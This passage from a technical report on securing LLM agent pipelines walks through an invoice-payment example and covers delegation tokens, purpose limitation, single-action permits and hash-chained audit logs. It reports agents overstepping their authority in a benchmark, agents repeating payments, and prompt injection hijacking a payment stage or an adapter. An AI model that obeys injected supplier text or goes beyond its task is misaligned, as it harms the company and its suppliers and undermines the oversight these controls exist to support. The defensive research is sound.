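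The record can also stop at the edge of an organisation. Transaction tokens are valid only inside one trust domain, and the bank is outside it. The bank's log may begin with "the company's payment program", while the clerk, the orchestrator and the model version appear only in the company's records. To join their logs, the two sides need a common payment reference. Within a shared token format, McGuinness's actor profile requires an issuer to reject a chain that is too long rather than silently shorten it. The receipts draft adds a flag that lets recipients detect missing receipts, but the flag covers only the actors visible in the token. If an issuer removed an actor before creating the token, the remaining receipts can still look complete.

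Letting an actor supply its own name is another weakness. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a program that has no suitable token to describe the principal in an unsigned note. The token service must still authenticate the program and decide whether it may request such a token, but the draft lets each organisation set the rules for that decision. If the rules let READ name any principal, a hijacked READ could claim to act for the finance director. McGuinness is stricter and requires servers to reject by default any grant in which an actor vouches for its own delegation.

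A compromised stage with a valid key is harder to deal with. Suppose text in a supplier's message hijacks PAY's model. The attacker doesn't need to steal anything, because PAY's own code will fetch the token and sign the proof. Every signature is valid, and the record correctly names PAY but doesn't show that its model was following someone else's instructions. The payment service can still limit the damage by checking each request against the token's narrow scope and signed details, and refusing a different supplier or a larger amount. But a harmful request that matches the token would pass. Short token lifetimes help only after somebody notices and the server stops issuing tokens to PAY, since services may accept existing tokens until they expire.

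### The privacy cost of showing the whole chain

Every recipient of a full chain can learn which employee started a job, which internal tools the company uses and who supplies its software. If someone steals PAY's complete token from the bank, the thief learns the clerk's identifier and the exact model version, and knowing the version would help the thief write a prompt injection for that model. Raut's draft therefore requires the token service to remove optional internal details, such as the model version, when a token leaves the trust domain. Krishnan and colleagues offer versions that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the actor.

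For invoice 44, the bank needs to know the company, the program that is paying and a payment reference. The company can store the full chain under the same reference and keep it private. But if the bank and the company later dispute the payment, the bank will depend on the company for a complete and honest record.

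## How the purpose of a stage is stated and checked

PAY's token includes a purpose, "invoice.pay", along with the identities of those involved. Purpose needs its own field because a permission alone can allow too much. Suppose MATCH may read suppliers' bank details so that, when checking an invoice, it can confirm that the company has an account on file for the supplier. The company could use the same permission to find suppliers with foreign accounts and send them offers for a currency service. Both uses would run the same database query for each supplier, so a policy that considers only the stage, the action and the data would allow both.

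### Purpose in data protection law

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation. The same article also sets out data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

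Using bank details to choose whom to send offers to would probably violate purpose limitation. Reading three thousand suppliers' details to check one invoice would violate data minimisation, even though checking an invoice is a legitimate purpose. (The GDPR protects people and not companies, so it covers supplier 9's details if supplier 9 is, say, a self-employed electrician.)

Organisations may define an agent's purpose vaguely because it can do so many things. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. According to a summary in Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), organisations might set purposes too broadly or give agents unrestricted access to data. A purpose like "business operations" would cover both the invoice check and the offers. *ICO tech futures report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, recommends a specific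 purpose for each processing activity. In a pipeline, that could mean at least one purpose for each stage.

### Checking a claimed purpose against the data

Code can check purposes if the company attaches them to its data. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, describe how. Each piece of data has intended purposes, which are the uses that the company's privacy policy permits. Each request has an access purpose, the reason given for reading the data. Byun and Li add this reason to the end of the database query, so the two lookups would differ only in their last word:

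```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE id = 9 FOR check_invoice
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE id = 9 FOR own_offers
```

The purposes form a tree, in which each purpose includes everything below it. The company's tree might look like this:

```
Any purpose
├── Accounts
│   ├── Check invoice
│   ├── Pay invoice
│   └── Notify supplier
└── Marketing
    ├── Own offers
    └── Partner offers
```

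The label on a piece of data has a set A of allowed purposes and a set F of forbidden ones. Together they permit

A↓ − F↕,

where A↓ is A plus everything below it in the tree, and F↕ is F plus everything above or below it. Suppose the label on the bank details allows "any purpose" but forbids "marketing":

1. A↓ contains all eight purposes.
2. F↕ contains "marketing", the two kinds of offers below it and "any purpose" above it.
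3. Subtracting F↕ from A↓ leaves "accounts" and the three purposes below it.

MATCH's query for the purpose "check invoice" passes, and a query for "own offers" fails. A query for "any purpose" also fails because it would include marketing, so giving a vaguer purpose doesn't get around the ban. A label can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single value, so the company could permit offers to one supplier who has agreed to receive them.

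All this depends on the claimed purpose being true. Byun and Li discuss three ways to establish the purpose. Users can state it themselves, which "requires complete trust on the users". The system can register a purpose for each program, but this works only if the program has a single job. The system can also infer the purpose from the context, such as the user's department and the time of day, but this is hard to do accurately.

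Byun and Li chose to have users state their purpose and have the system check that their role permits it. In one of their examples, only marketing staff who handle service updates can state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. In the invoice pipeline, the enforcement point could accept the purpose "check invoice" only from a program with MATCH's certificate.

### Why one action rarely proves a purpose

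Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, criticize role-based checks because a user with the right role can still claim one purpose and pursue another. They argue that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can see the logged actions but has to infer the plan.

The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He is allowed to send a patient's record to his practice only for treatment. In the model, he can diagnose the patient directly from the X-ray 90% of the time. Otherwise he has to send it to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time.

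If the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the physician sent the record anyway, the auditor has found a violation, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis and so can't have been part of the best plan for treatment. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record fits a plan to treat the patient and a plan to make money for his practice equally well, so the auditor can't tell which he had. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

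In general, let L be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and let N(p) be everything that someone planning only for purpose p might do. The auditor can prove a violation of the rule "only for p" if

L ∩ N(p) = ∅.

If the two sets overlap, the audit is inconclusive. A more detailed log makes L smaller and can expose more violations, but it can't rule out a second purpose that would have led to the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider proving compliance "practically impossible". They add that someone whose actions all fit the permitted purpose is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

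A single MATCH query for supplier 9's account fits "check invoice" whatever the real reason was. Three thousand queries for different suppliers during the job for invoice 44 don't fit any sensible plan for checking that invoice. An auditor can notice this only if the log links each query to its job.

To find out whether people think about purpose this way, the researchers surveyed 187 people about a hospital rule that allows sharing records with specialists only for treatment. In one scenario, a case worker shared a record to treat the patient but the treatment failed, and 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. In another, the case worker only wanted to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, and 71% said the case worker had broken the rule. Most respondents judged the plan rather than the result, but the questions mentioned the plan, which may have influenced their answers.

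The method is hard to use because the auditor needs a model of everything the person could have done. With 16,250 possible states, one audit took up to 70 minutes on a laptop. The method also assumes that people plan perfectly, which Tschantz and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Language models also plan imperfectly and make pointless tool calls, so an unnecessary query from MATCH would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a hidden purpose.

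A fixed chain allows a simpler check because the company has already written down the plan. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, ties each purpose to a workflow, a set sequence of tasks. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) also requires that the workflow can still achieve its purpose. If APPROVE has rejected invoice 44, the job can no longer end in a payment, so code could refuse any later request for bank details with the purpose "pay invoice".

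### Who sets the purpose field

The purpose of a stage can come from the principal, the orchestrator or the model itself.

| Who sets it | Example for MATCH | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, through the clerk | "Settle invoice 44" | Confirm the clerk's identity and right to start the job | Describes the whole job, so it is too broad for one stage |
| The orchestrator, from a fixed list | "Check invoice" | Look up whether MATCH may use this purpose | Is the same for every action in the stage |
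| The model, in its own words | "Reading the account to verify supplier 9's invoice" | Compare it with the original request | Can repeat whatever the supplier's text suggests |

For invoice 44, it makes sense to combine the clerk's request with the orchestrator's list. The clerk states the purpose of the job, and the orchestrator assigns each stage a narrower one. Both can do this before any model reads the attachment, so a hidden line in it can't change either purpose. As with permissions, this is harder when an agent chooses its own steps.

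A purpose stated in the model's own words is more specific but much weaker as evidence, because the same model produces both the request and the reason for it. In the FORGE experiment, the injected text presented a leak of merger plans as a mandatory compliance audit. An agent that followed this text could easily have given "compliance audit" as its purpose. Checking whether the reason sounds legitimate wouldn't help, because the attacker wrote it to sound that way.

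A better check compares the model's request with what the user originally wanted. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, every prompt that an agent derives from another includes the parent prompt and the user's original request. An optional validator, which can be a language model, scores how far the new prompt has drifted from the original request on a scale from 0 to 1.

Checks should compare each request with the original as well as with its parent, because drift can happen in small steps. "Settle invoice 44" might lead to "check supplier 9's bank details", then "compare them with similar suppliers", then "list all suppliers' accounts". Each step seems reasonable after the one before it, but listing all suppliers' accounts goes far beyond settling one invoice.

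Rajagopalan and Rao describe the validator as a measurement tool, not a security boundary. Its score is advisory, and it runs only on prompts that have already passed the signature and policy checks. They report that their whole system detected every attack in six categories, including gradual changes of meaning, but they postponed publishing the full evaluation, so it is hard to know how often the score alone would be wrong. It would probably miss a false payee, because "pay 5,000 euros for invoice 44" followed by an attacker's account number is still very close to what the clerk asked for.

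### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

An agent can also go beyond a request when there is no attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization drift and presents a benchmark for it, with 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. The researchers tested 13 models in 25,207 runs.

Each task has a way to finish within the agent's authority and at least one tempting way to exceed it. The agent can exceed it by:

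- reading data the task doesn't need
- using a tool for something the task doesn't cover
- extending the task to other people or goals
- continuing after the task should have ended, for example by scheduling a follow-up

In one task, a user wants an agent to create a poll to find a time for a planning meeting, close it after four people have voted, and report the winning time. Three tool calls are enough, but their results include details such as a note recommending a calendar invitation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task, then sent invitations and saved a summary, neither of which anyone had requested. It listed both in its final answer and offered to post the result to Slack.

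Ordinary code counted the violations by comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls for that task. A language model judged whether the agent had finished the job, without seeing the forbidden steps. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
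| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The six most capable of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five versions of Qwen, crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Weaker models did so less often, partly because they did less overall. Ministral-3-14B had the highest share of runs that succeeded without crossing a boundary. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model crossed fewer boundaries than the smallest.

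The agents usually didn't need to cross a boundary to succeed. Of the 644 tasks that the researchers analysed for this question, 86% had at least one successful run without a violation. No model finished another 54 tasks, and in the remaining 35 every successful run included a violation. Each task had up to 32 attempts, so the 86% figure shows that compliance was possible but not that it was easy. On average, only 34% of the attempts at a task were both successful and compliant.

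The most common problem was agents reading unnecessary data, which tended to happen early in a run. Agents extended the task or kept working past its end mostly in the second half. Cao and colleagues had a model match the violations to laws in four jurisdictions, and the GDPR's data minimisation rule was the most frequent match for every model tested. They caution that these matches don't establish that anyone broke the law.

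These percentages don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks to tempt them. A task passed the automatic check only if agents crossed a boundary in at least two of eight trial runs. If agents ignored a temptation, a model could revise the task to make the temptation stronger. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used for the trials, then had the highest violation rate in the main test. The selection may have favoured tasks that this model in particular gets wrong.

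Some of the boundaries are also debatable. The user in the poll task wants the follow-up to suit "the team's familiarity with each other", yet looking up the voters' profiles counts as a violation. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found that only 12 met all five quality criteria. The other eight had problems with the compliant route, the definition of success or both.

The results are a good reason not to let a capable model decide what its own purpose covers. Planning the steps in advance didn't solve the problem. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using a planner and executor reduced the violation rate from 61% to 8%, but the success rate in runs without a violation fell from 94% to 23%. The benchmark covers single agents in single sessions, so it doesn't measure how drift accumulates across pipeline stages.

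### What a purpose field can enforce

Code can reliably use a purpose field to look up which data a stage may read. Part of the table for invoice 44 might look like this:

| Stage | Purpose | Data it may read |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH | Check invoice | Supplier 9's purchase orders and account on file |
| PAY | Pay invoice | Supplier 9's account on file |
| PAY | Notify supplier | Supplier 9's email address on file |

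The enforcement point allows a request only if its stage, purpose and data all appear in the same row of the table. No row lists marketing as a purpose, so the enforcement point refuses marketing requests, which enforces purpose limitation. Each row covers only supplier 9, which helps enforce data minimisation.

A lookup like this would have stopped much of the drift in the benchmark. Cao and colleagues would have prevented every violation they recorded if they had used their lists of forbidden calls to block those calls instead of counting them. But the lists can't catch an overreach that nobody thought of. A table of permitted data doesn't have this gap, although someone still has to work out what each purpose requires.

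Tschantz and colleagues used a planning model to simulate a physician who can either read the records of potential patients or study general medicine. For a patient with a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing treatment from that physician, reading the record made sense only if it was about 9,700 times as useful as studying. A hospital could turn this result into a simple rule that a physician may not read a stranger's record unless the stranger is much more likely than average to need that physician's care.

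The lookup controls access to data but not what happens to the data afterwards. Byun and Li explicitly leave information flow out of their system. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Hayati and Abadi, that attaches purposes to both data and code and rejects a program if data could reach code with a different purpose. The orchestrator could similarly label data with its purpose. For example, if MATCH read bank details for "check invoice", the orchestrator could refuse to pass them to a stage that writes offers.

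Within MATCH, though, no lookup can establish what the model used the account number for, so the purpose field only documents what someone declared. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a log-checking algorithm that handles conditions about time automatically but leaves questions of purpose to be settled by other means. The record should state who set each purpose, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the model's own explanation for an instruction from the company.

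## How an approval is tied to one exact action

The details of a payment can change after APPROVE has accepted it, so PAY can have the right identity and purpose and still send a payment that nobody approved. To prevent this, an approval has to identify one exact payment, and the program that sends the money has to check that it is sending that one.

### Proposal, admission and effect

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) separate three events: a model proposes an action, a control admits it, and an outside system carries it out (what they call the effect). The action's details can change between admission and effect because other programs often have to translate it along the way.

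One of their examples closely resembles invoice 44. APPROVE allows a payment of 5,000 euros to "supplier 9". The bank needs an account number, so an adapter (a program that converts requests into the bank's format) replaces "supplier 9" with a number and signs the result. An attacker who controls the adapter can put in a different account, and the request will still have a valid signature, a permitted action and the right amount.

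The signature proves that the adapter produced the request, but not that the account belongs to supplier 9. Keeping account numbers out of READ's output doesn't help, because the false number enters after READ, MATCH and APPROVE have finished.

### From a request to a permit

A permit is a short-lived, single-use approval for one exact action. To create one, the enforcement point first writes the action in a standard form, so that the same payment always produces the same text:

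```json
{
  "action": "submit_transfer",
  "amount_cents": 500000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "from": "payments-account",
  "reference": "invoice 44",
  "to": "supplier:9"
}
```

It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that text:

h = SHA-256(standard form).

If anyone changes one digit of the amount, the hash no longer matches. The enforcement point puts the hash in a permit with other fields and signs the whole permit.

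| Field | Value for invoice 44 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The hash h | A different amount, payee or reference |
| Principal | The company | Use on behalf of a subsidiary |
| Stage | PAY | Use by READ |
| Purpose | Pay invoice | Use in a different kind of job |
| Policy version | 43 | Use after the company changes its rules |
| Recipient | The payment service | Use at another service |
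| Expiry | One minute after issue | Late use |
| Single-use number | A random number | A second use |

Permits in CONTINUITY have nearly the same fields, with a task identifier instead of a purpose.

The payment service, which holds the bank credentials, checks the permit immediately before it sends the money:

1. It verifies the signature on the permit and uses the caller's certificate to confirm that the caller is PAY.
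2. It computes the hash of the transfer it is about to send and compares it with the hash in the permit.
3. It confirms that the permit has not expired, that the policy version is current and that the company has not withdrawn the root grant.
4. It marks the single-use number as used, or refuses if the number is already marked.
5. It sends the transfer.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* also includes the state of the relevant data in the hash. For example, an approval to change one version of a program's source code can't be used to change another version.

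The last-minute check matters because an approval can go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves a payment for an invoice and then blocks the supplier. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task, so blocking the supplier invalidates the approval.

Programmers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies it with a benchmark of 66 agent tasks. Combining three defences, including prompt rewriting and monitoring for changes, only reduced the vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8%. A check inside the payment service makes the gap much shorter, but the supplier's status could still change while the bank is processing the transfer.

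### Proving a legitimate change

If the enforcement point issues the permit before the adapter looks up the supplier's account number, the permit covers "supplier 9". Its hash won't match a transfer to an account number, so the payment service will refuse every payment. If the enforcement point issues the permit after the lookup, the permit covers whatever account the adapter chose, including an attacker's.

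Zheng and Yang let the adapter change the payee only with evidence from an independent directory. For invoice 44, this would work as follows:

1. The adapter asks the company's supplier directory for supplier 9's account.
2. The directory returns a signed statement that links "supplier 9" to an account number. The statement also names the job and the adapter, and it has an expiry time.
3. The adapter puts the number in the request and attaches the statement.
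4. The enforcement point compares the request before and after. It confirms that only the payee has changed and that both values match the directory's statement.
5. It issues a permit for the final request, including the account number.

A hijacked adapter can't sign on the directory's behalf, so it can't justify the attacker's account. It also can't use a genuine statement about supplier 8, because the name wouldn't match.

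Each kind of change needs its own rule, and Zheng and Yang have implemented only this one. To pay an invoice in another currency, the company would need a signed exchange rate and a rule for rounding.

The directory can also be wrong. If a fraudster persuades the accounts office to change supplier 9's bank details, the directory will sign a statement for the fraudster's account and every later check will pass. The company needs a separate way to confirm new bank details, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file.

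### Making PAY wait for APPROVE

The enforcement point also has to check that APPROVE accepted the invoice. The orchestrator normally starts PAY last, but a bug or a direct call to PAY could skip the approval. The company can prevent this by making a signed statement from APPROVE a precondition for any permit the enforcement point issues to PAY.

A statement that APPROVE finished must include the decision and the hash of the payment as APPROVE received it. The decision is needed because APPROVE also finishes when it rejects an invoice. Without the hash, the approval of invoice 43 could release the money for invoice 44.

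Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, describes a general procedure for preconditions:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central program returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent collects each statement from a separate source. The source signs the identifier, an expiry time and the facts it has checked.
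3. The central program verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and confirms that no statement is missing.
4. It applies a fixed policy to the facts, then either carries out the action or issues a narrow permit.

For invoice 44, the list might include APPROVE's decision and a statement from the supplier register that supplier 9 is not blocked. The agent can carry these statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the sources' keys.

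After a successful action, the central program issues a signed receipt, which can be required for the next action. The notice to supplier 9 could require the receipt for the transfer, so the supplier would not be told about a payment that failed. Rajagopalan and Rao store similar proofs, such as "approval granted", in the job's shared state. They also number each version of that state and reject requests with an old number, so an attacker can't replay a request from earlier in the job.

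As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, a valid signature doesn't make a statement true, so a precondition doesn't help if hidden text has misled APPROVE's model.

### The same idea in software production

Software companies have a similar problem. A program passes through several steps, such as writing, testing and packaging, and an attacker who gets into one of them can add malicious code. in-toto is a framework that ties these steps together with signed statements. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment*, it has two main parts:

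- The project's owner writes a layout, which lists the steps, who may carry out each one and how the files pass between them.
- Whoever carries out a step signs a record of it, called a link.

A user's computer can check the links against the layout before installing the program. The check fails if the layout requires a test and no authorised tester has signed for one. In *In-Toto*, Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the framework on 30 past compromises of software production. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, gave in-toto its highest maturity level in April, so the approach is well established for software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reuses in-toto's signed statements to record how AI agents changed a program.

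In the invoice pipeline, the layout would list the four stages, and APPROVE's signed decision would be one of the links. A user can check a finished program and still decide not to install it, but a bank transfer must be checked before PAY sends it.

in-toto also doesn't set rules for the security of each step. If an attacker takes over a compiler that is authorised to sign, the compiler can produce a valid link for a malicious program. CONTINUITY tries to close this gap by checking how the output of a step relates to its input. This is practical for an account lookup, where the directory supplies the answer, but much harder for a compiler.

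### Contracts between components

CONTINUITY gives every component a contract with four parts, written

C = (A, G, P, M).

| Part | Meaning | For the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Assumptions about the input | The enforcement point has authorised the payment |
| G | Guarantees about the output | The payee is an account number in the bank's format |
| P | Fields that must stay the same | Amount, currency and reference |
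| M | Permitted changes and their rules | The payee, if the directory's statement matches |

The components are compatible if an earlier component guarantees everything that a later one assumes. During a run, a guarantee is valid only after the component that makes it has passed its own checks. Each component signs a receipt containing the hashes of its input and output, and the verifier independently determines which fields changed.

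Zheng and Yang tested this with 32 types of fault, such as changing an amount, using one component's key to sign for another and replaying a permit. They ran each fault in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variations in each, for a total of 2,560 attacks. They also built six simpler configurations for comparison.

| Configuration | Attacks that had a harmful effect |
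|---|---|
| No controls | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at admission | 96.9% |
| Policy check that also covers where values came from | 84.4% |
| Permit for the final action only | 81.3% |
| Policy check at admission and permit for the final action | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The configuration with a 65.6% failure rate has a check at each end, but nothing connects them. It checks the payment to "supplier 9", then issues a permit for whatever the adapter produces. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which included a real alias lookup, and escalated all 200 tasks that used unvalidated outside data.

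Zheng and Yang founded ZAST.AI, a security company. These conformance tests measure whether a system follows its own specification, not how often attacks would succeed in use. The tests didn't involve a language model, and the researchers chose the faults and built the weaker configurations themselves. The 2,560 attacks consist of 20 variations on each of 128 combinations of fault and setting, but the variations added almost no evidence. In every row, the percentage equals the share of the 128 combinations that the configuration failed to contain.

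The researchers then removed one check at a time and counted how many of the 128 combinations became harmful again.

| Check removed | Combinations that became harmful |
|---|---|
| Where each value came from | 24 |
| Contract rules | 24 |
| Blocking of other routes to the outside system | 24 |
| Authentication of the root grant | 16 |
| Approval of values from untrusted sources | 12 |
| Directory statements | 8 |
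| Protection against replay | 8 |
| Any one of nine others, such as the policy version or the caller's identity | 4 |
| The rule that authority cannot grow | 0 |

Other checks caught the same faults, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that the rule is useless. As with FORGE, permits work only if no program can reach the bank without a permit.

Verifying the evidence for one action took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole process took 7.17 milliseconds. These times leave out network delays and the durable storage that a real payment system would need. The evidence for three components took up about 12 kilobytes.

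*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* tested its related design with live models. It recorded no unauthorised execution in 400 coding runs, 231 of which completed their task safely. Of the rest, 73 produced output that the system could not parse, 61 lacked authorisation for the effect, and 35 carried out an authorised action without completing the task.

### One approval, several payments

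A single-use number stops anyone from using the same permit twice, but it doesn't stop the enforcement point from issuing a second permit for the same approval. Suppose the bank makes the transfer but its reply never arrives. PAY's model treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. If the enforcement point records only which permits PAY has used, it will issue a new one with a new number, and the company will pay twice.

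In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make such requests. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and simulated different kinds of uncertain outcome. The agents repeated the call in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when a confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. Retrying after a timeout is often sensible, so it would be hard to solve this by telling agents not to retry.

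PAY's policy limits it to one transfer per job, but the limit works only if the count of transfers isn't lost. If the count is in the model's conversation, a crash or a return to an earlier checkpoint can erase it. Replanning and delegation can also produce a new request for an action the system has already taken. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore recommends storing approvals, and the number of times the system has executed each approved action, outside the prompt, where the agent can't change them.

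The issuer has to keep this count because it is the one that can turn an old approval into a new permit. If a person approves b executions, usually one, the system needs to ensure that

effects ≤ executions started ≤ executions issued ≤ b.

CapLease, the system that Xu, Fan and colleagues built, does this in three steps:

1. **Issue.** The issuer looks for a record of the same action and the same human confirmation. If it finds one, it returns that record instead of creating another.
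2. **Prepare.** Just before the call, the system marks the record as in progress. It does this in one indivisible operation, so two copies of PAY can't both start. It also creates a key that stays the same for every retry.
3. **Commit.** When the bank returns a receipt with that key, the system marks the record as complete.

If PAY crashes after step 2, the restarted job finds the record and sends the transfer again with the same key. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the earlier result without moving more money. If the bank doesn't support them, CapLease can't guarantee a single payment, because it can't determine whether the first request went through.

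CapLease produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 trials that killed and restarted the program at different points, as long as the receiving system honoured the key. A plain server with the same records did equally well in matched tests, so the protection comes from the stored count and not from the token's design. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The issuer also has to recognise the same action when the agent words it differently. Using a standard form for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. If the company does owe supplier 9 a second payment of 5,000 euros, a person has to confirm it again, which creates a new record.

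Other systems are stricter about retries. In *Agenra* (2026), a call uses up its permit even if the tool fails. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reserves a single-use call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat it while the outcome is unknown. This is safer when a bank doesn't support retry keys, but someone has to find out what happened to the first transfer and perhaps approve another.

### Approved actions with extra effects

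An approved action can have effects that nobody approved, even if it runs only once. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has approval to change an invoice's status to "paid". The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, and this trigger adds a notification. The call matches its approval and returns success, even though nobody approved the notification.

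EffectMatch catches this by running the change in a database transaction that it can still undo. It lists all the changes and saves them only if the list matches the approved one. In a test with 12 business tasks, the researchers wrote down the approved changes in advance and introduced faults such as a missing or altered value. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and kept all 36 correct ones. A simpler system that cancelled a task only when a tool reported an error accepted every wrong result.

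A bank transfer usually can't be held in a transaction like this. For such actions, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand but can only compare the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or unclear, EffectMatch stops the steps that depend on it. For invoice 44, PAY would hold back the notice to supplier 9 until the bank's records showed one transfer of 5,000 euros to the right account.

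## What the audit record of each stage contains

Suppose supplier 9 writes in January that the money for invoice 44 never arrived. By then the permit has expired and the models' prompts may be gone, so the company depends on its audit records. The record of each step should answer these questions:

| Fields | Question |
|---|---|
| Time, job, stage and step | When did this happen, and at what point in the job? |
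| Principal and invoking entity | On whose authority did the stage run, and who called it? |
| Purpose, and who set it | Why did the stage have this data and these permissions? |
| Software, model and policy versions | What exactly was running? |
| Hashes and labels of the inputs | What did the stage read, and how trustworthy was the source? |
| Requested and executed action | What did the model ask for, and what did the code send? |
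| Decision and rule | Did the enforcement point allow the action, and under which rule? |
| Permit | Which approval covered this exact action? |
| Effect | What changed outside the pipeline? |
| Hashes and labels of the outputs | What did the stage pass on? |

In Shah and Kathrotia's design, ordinary code writes every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The code should also record blocked requests, since one from READ may be the first sign of a hidden instruction in the attachment.

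### The record for PAY

With invented values and shortened hashes, the record of PAY's transfer might look like this:

```json
{
  "seq": 1187,
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:00:42Z",
  "job": "2026-1205-03",
  "stage": "PAY",
  "step": "transfer",
  "principal": "company-accounts",
  "invoked_by": "spiffe://company.example/orchestrator",
  "purpose": { "value": "pay_invoice", "set_by": "orchestrator" },
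  "software": "spiffe://company.example/pay 2.4.1",
  "model": "example-model-2026-11",
  "policy_version": 43,
  "inputs": [
    { "id": "release-44",   "hash": "c41e", "labels": ["public", "trusted"] },
    { "id": "approval-44",  "hash": "90b7", "labels": ["internal", "trusted"] },
    { "id": "directory-9",  "hash": "2fd8", "labels": ["internal", "trusted"] }
  ],
  "requested": { "to": "supplier:9", "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "EUR" },
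  "executed":  { "to": "account (keyed hash 71ac)", "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "pay-transfer-1",
  "permit": "b20f",
  "effect": { "status": "accepted", "bank_reference": "TR-88213" },
  "outputs": [ { "id": "bank-reply-44", "hash": "a6e3", "labels": ["internal", "trusted"] } ],
  "prev_hash": "5d19",
  "hash": "e7a2"
}
```

The payment service writes this entry after the bank replies. It also writes an earlier one, with the effect marked as pending, before it contacts the bank. If the program crashes in between, the pending entry shows that a transfer may have gone out.

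The record stores the request separately from the executed transfer because the adapter replaces "supplier 9" with an account number before the transfer is made. An investigator can check that account number against the directory's signed statement. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes the same separation in its record format, which runs from the model's proposed action to the action's observed effects.

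Some proposed standards require less. AIMS, a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force on identifying AI agents, lists seven minimum audit fields. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that these fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that PAY made a transfer without showing who got the money.

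An investigator can use the input hashes to work backwards. The hash of "approval-44" also appears among the outputs in APPROVE's record. The inputs in that record lead back to MATCH and READ, and from there to the attachment.

### How a hash chain works

Someone with access to the log could change a record after the fact. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one. If rᵢ is the ith record, its hash is

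hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

In a toy hash-chained log that can be checked by hand, each entry contains only an amount in hundreds of euros. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the amount, and dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

Suppose the purchase order was for 3,000 euros, APPROVE accepted the invoice for 5,000, and someone later changed MATCH's entry from 30 to 50 to hide the mismatch.

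| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| MATCH | 30, changed to 50 | 89 | 12 |
| APPROVE | 50 | 91 | 37 |
| PAY | 50 | 8 | 18 |

The culprit changed only one entry, but recomputing the chain now gives a different hash for every entry from MATCH onwards. MATCH's hash comes out as 12, but the log still has 89. If the culprit replaced the 89 with 12, they would also have to replace APPROVE's hash and every hash after it.

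In the toy version, it would be easy to find another amount with the same hash. A real log hashes the whole record with SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same hash.

### What a hash chain misses

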